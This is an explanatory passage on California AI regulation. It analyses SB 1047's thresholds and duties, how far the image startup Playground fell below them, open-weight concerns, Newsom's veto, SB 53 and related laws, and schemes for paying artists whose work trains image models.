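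The next day the investor Nic Carter joked on X that Anthropic had compared its product to nuclear weapons 800 times and that this had now backfired. Doshi, posting as Suhail (2026), replied that it was naive to think so and that the order was "part of the expected plan for reg capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry or firm gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In Doshi's version, a company warns that AI is dangerous, the government steps in, and the company helps write rules that match what it already does. The company then has little to change, but its rivals have to follow the rules too.

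The order is poor evidence for this. It applied only to Anthropic, not its rivals, and led the company to cut its own customers off from its most advanced models. But Doshi was describing a plan that would take time, and some later events fit it better. Enterprise DNA, a business-technology site, reported that five AI companies were helping to design federal launch thresholds after their own models had cleared the system.

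His claim that Anthropic planned this is harder to support. A company that sincerely thought AI dangerous would also adopt precautions early and ask the government to impose them on everyone else, so its lobbying would look much the same. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly made the same accusation, most recently in a dispute with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei that Fortune (2026) covered in August. Anthropic answers that it tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour small ones. This can be checked against the laws, at least for startups.

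### What SB 1047 required

The doom argument partly influenced the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported it, traces part of the bill's history to a friend of the blog's author who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator. The text, however, covered specific disasters. It defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, and other harms of comparable gravity. A political deepfake or a sexual image of a real person would not ordinarily have qualified.

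The bill defined a covered model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, with that computing costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the cost threshold would have remained, adjusted for inflation.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the new version as a covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the new version counted as a derivative, and the original developer still had duties concerning it.

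Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give one to the state's attorney general. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

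The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue developers for violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model just over the threshold, that meant about $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

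### How far Playground was from the threshold

Doshi put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000. The bill's cost threshold was $100 million, about 167 times as much. Playground had reportedly raised $40 million by the end of 2023. Even if it had spent all of that on one training run, it would have reached only 40% of the threshold.

Playground was even further from meeting the computing test. Each of its H100 chips can do roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, allowing for time spent waiting for data, so its cluster of 256 could do about 10<sup>17</sup>. At that rate, reaching the required 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take a billion seconds, or more than 30 years. Playground released v2 less than three months after switching the cluster on, and in that time the cluster could have done less than 1% of the required operations.

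A company with $40 million could in principle spend $10 million on fine-tuning, enough to meet the lower cost threshold. But it would also have had to use 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would have taken the same cluster nearly ten years, and start from a covered model, whereas Playground v1 started from a much smaller one.

So Wiener was right, at least about companies like Playground, when he said in the bill's defence that only the biggest AI companies would have to adopt safety measures (Fortune, August 2024). Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, similarly wrote in *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* (Gandhi, 2024) that the bill was about the most powerful models. Gandhi added that it was wrong to describe the bill as a contest between innovation and regulation.

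The thresholds also weaken the claim, made by some of the petition's signers, that SB 1047 was a scheme by large companies to crush small ones. Google and Meta both lobbied against the bill, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes. But a bill that spares startups could still favor one large company over another. Anthropic, for example, could gain if the bill cost Meta more.

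### Would large companies have stopped releasing weights?

Opponents had a better argument about startups' use of open-weight models trained with more computing power than the bill's limit. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* distinguishes this concern from the familiar complaint that small developers can't afford compliance, which the bill's thresholds largely address.

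SB 1047 spares fine-tuners who spend less than $10 million, which leaves more of the responsibility with the company that released the original model. Suppose Meta releases a covered model and a stranger spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove its safeguards. The altered model is still a derivative of Meta's. If somebody then uses it in a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, a court may ask whether Meta took reasonable care before release. Meta can't recall the weights, and its lawyers might well advise against publishing the next set.

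Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote beside his signature on the *Open Letter* that the bill would make open weights "far too risky" for the big organisations that hobbyists and researchers rely on. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that favours open development, warned that startups would lose access to advanced models and depend on proprietary ones. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, said that research on AI safety also needs open models. Some opponents had commercial reasons to make these arguments, but others were academics. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, cited letters from researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California.

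Wiener accepted several amendments relevant to this problem. An early draft relied on what *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called a "limited duty exemption". The letter complained that developers would have to guarantee nobody could misuse their models. The final text dropped that exemption and required reasonable care, a standard that courts already apply to negligence. It also limited the shutdown duty to copies a developer controls, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model on somebody else's computer. The $10 million fine-tuning test, added in August, clarified when responsibility passed to someone else.

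In the same month, legislators removed a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen developers. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, exaggerated when it called this a change in name only, but the final version did keep a nine-member board and let a state agency set future computing thresholds and audit rules.

These changes reduced the risk for open-weight developers but did not remove it. It was unclear what reasonable care would mean when AI had few settled safety practices. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought companies would protect themselves by copying each other, which would make it legally risky to use a better but unusual safety method. A court might also have demanded more care for an open release because it can't be undone, and supporters could reasonably answer that it should.

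The danger to Playground was remote, because the bill gave Meta no reason to withhold the model Playground used. Playground v3 relied on Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters and which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute, six times the product of those two numbers, is about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1% of the bill's threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest 2024 release, which was also below the threshold. The bill might have deterred later and larger releases, which could have hurt startups building on them.

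### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of their use. He wrote that a small, specialised model might prove as dangerous as a huge one, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was deployed in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

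Many startups wanted the veto, but Newsom's reasoning should have worried them. The bill's thresholds kept them out of its scope. A law fully based on his argument would regulate some small companies according to what their models do.

The next law, SB 53, still included the thresholds. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and AiNews' *AI Regulations* describes it as the first American law on frontier AI models. It relies mainly on disclosure, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

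| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish information about safety practices and follow the published plan |
| Independent audit | Every year | None required |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
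| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 doesn't require developers to show that a model is safe enough to release. It therefore does much less to discourage open weights, but also less to stop a reckless company that describes its plans honestly and follows them. A business like Playground would again have been exempt, since it used far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, which fits Doshi's suspicion that the company wants its own practices written into law, but the law costs small rivals almost nothing.

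### Rules for image generators and payment to artists

Two other California laws affect image companies more directly. SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Providers must put a hidden marker in the images they generate, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool for checking whether an image came from their system. According to Enterprise DNA, the law takes effect on 2 August 2026. A company that licenses its model to others must also require them to keep the marking function working. This is awkward for developers who publish weights and sample code, since anyone can alter them.

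AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted work. It has no minimum size or cost, so it can apply to a firm that SB 1047 would not have covered. Doshi has made no known dated statement about either bill.

Knowing whose pictures went into a model is also the first step towards paying for them. Labenz and Doshi discussed payment on The Cognitive Revolution, comparing it with music streaming, but the programme's outline lists only the topic, not Doshi's answer. Broadly, a streaming service keeps roughly 30% of its revenue and divides the rest among rights holders according to how often people play their songs. Generated images have no equivalent of a play, because each one draws on what the model learned from its whole training set, and nobody can reliably say how much each original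 contributed.

An equal split would pay artists almost nothing. If an image service had $10 million in annual revenue, trained its model on two billion pictures, and gave artists a 70% share, each picture would earn about a third of a cent a year. An illustrator with 1,000 pictures in the collection would receive $3.50. Paying an artist whenever a user types that artist's name would send more money to the people whose styles are most in demand, but it would miss everyone whose work helped without being named. These payments would also shrink if finer controls led users to stop typing names, as Doshi hoped.

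If a developer agrees a fee for access to a collection before training, nobody has to trace each output. This suits stock-photo libraries, which already hold the rights to large numbers of pictures, better than it suits an illustrator with a personal website. It also makes entering the market more expensive. For a startup that needed only $600,000 of computing, the pictures could cost more than the computing, so a rule on payment might have affected Playground far more than anything in SB 1047.

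The last policy question in the interview was what minimum standards should apply to application developers, the companies that build products on a model, whoever trained it. Some critics of SB 1047 wanted the law to focus on these companies. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who signed the veto petition, urged Newsom to "regulate use cases" and leave developers free to publish models. For an image service, that could mean legal duties to filter requests, remove sexual images of real people and act on complaints. Ganguli's approach would have covered Playground, which already did some of this voluntarily.
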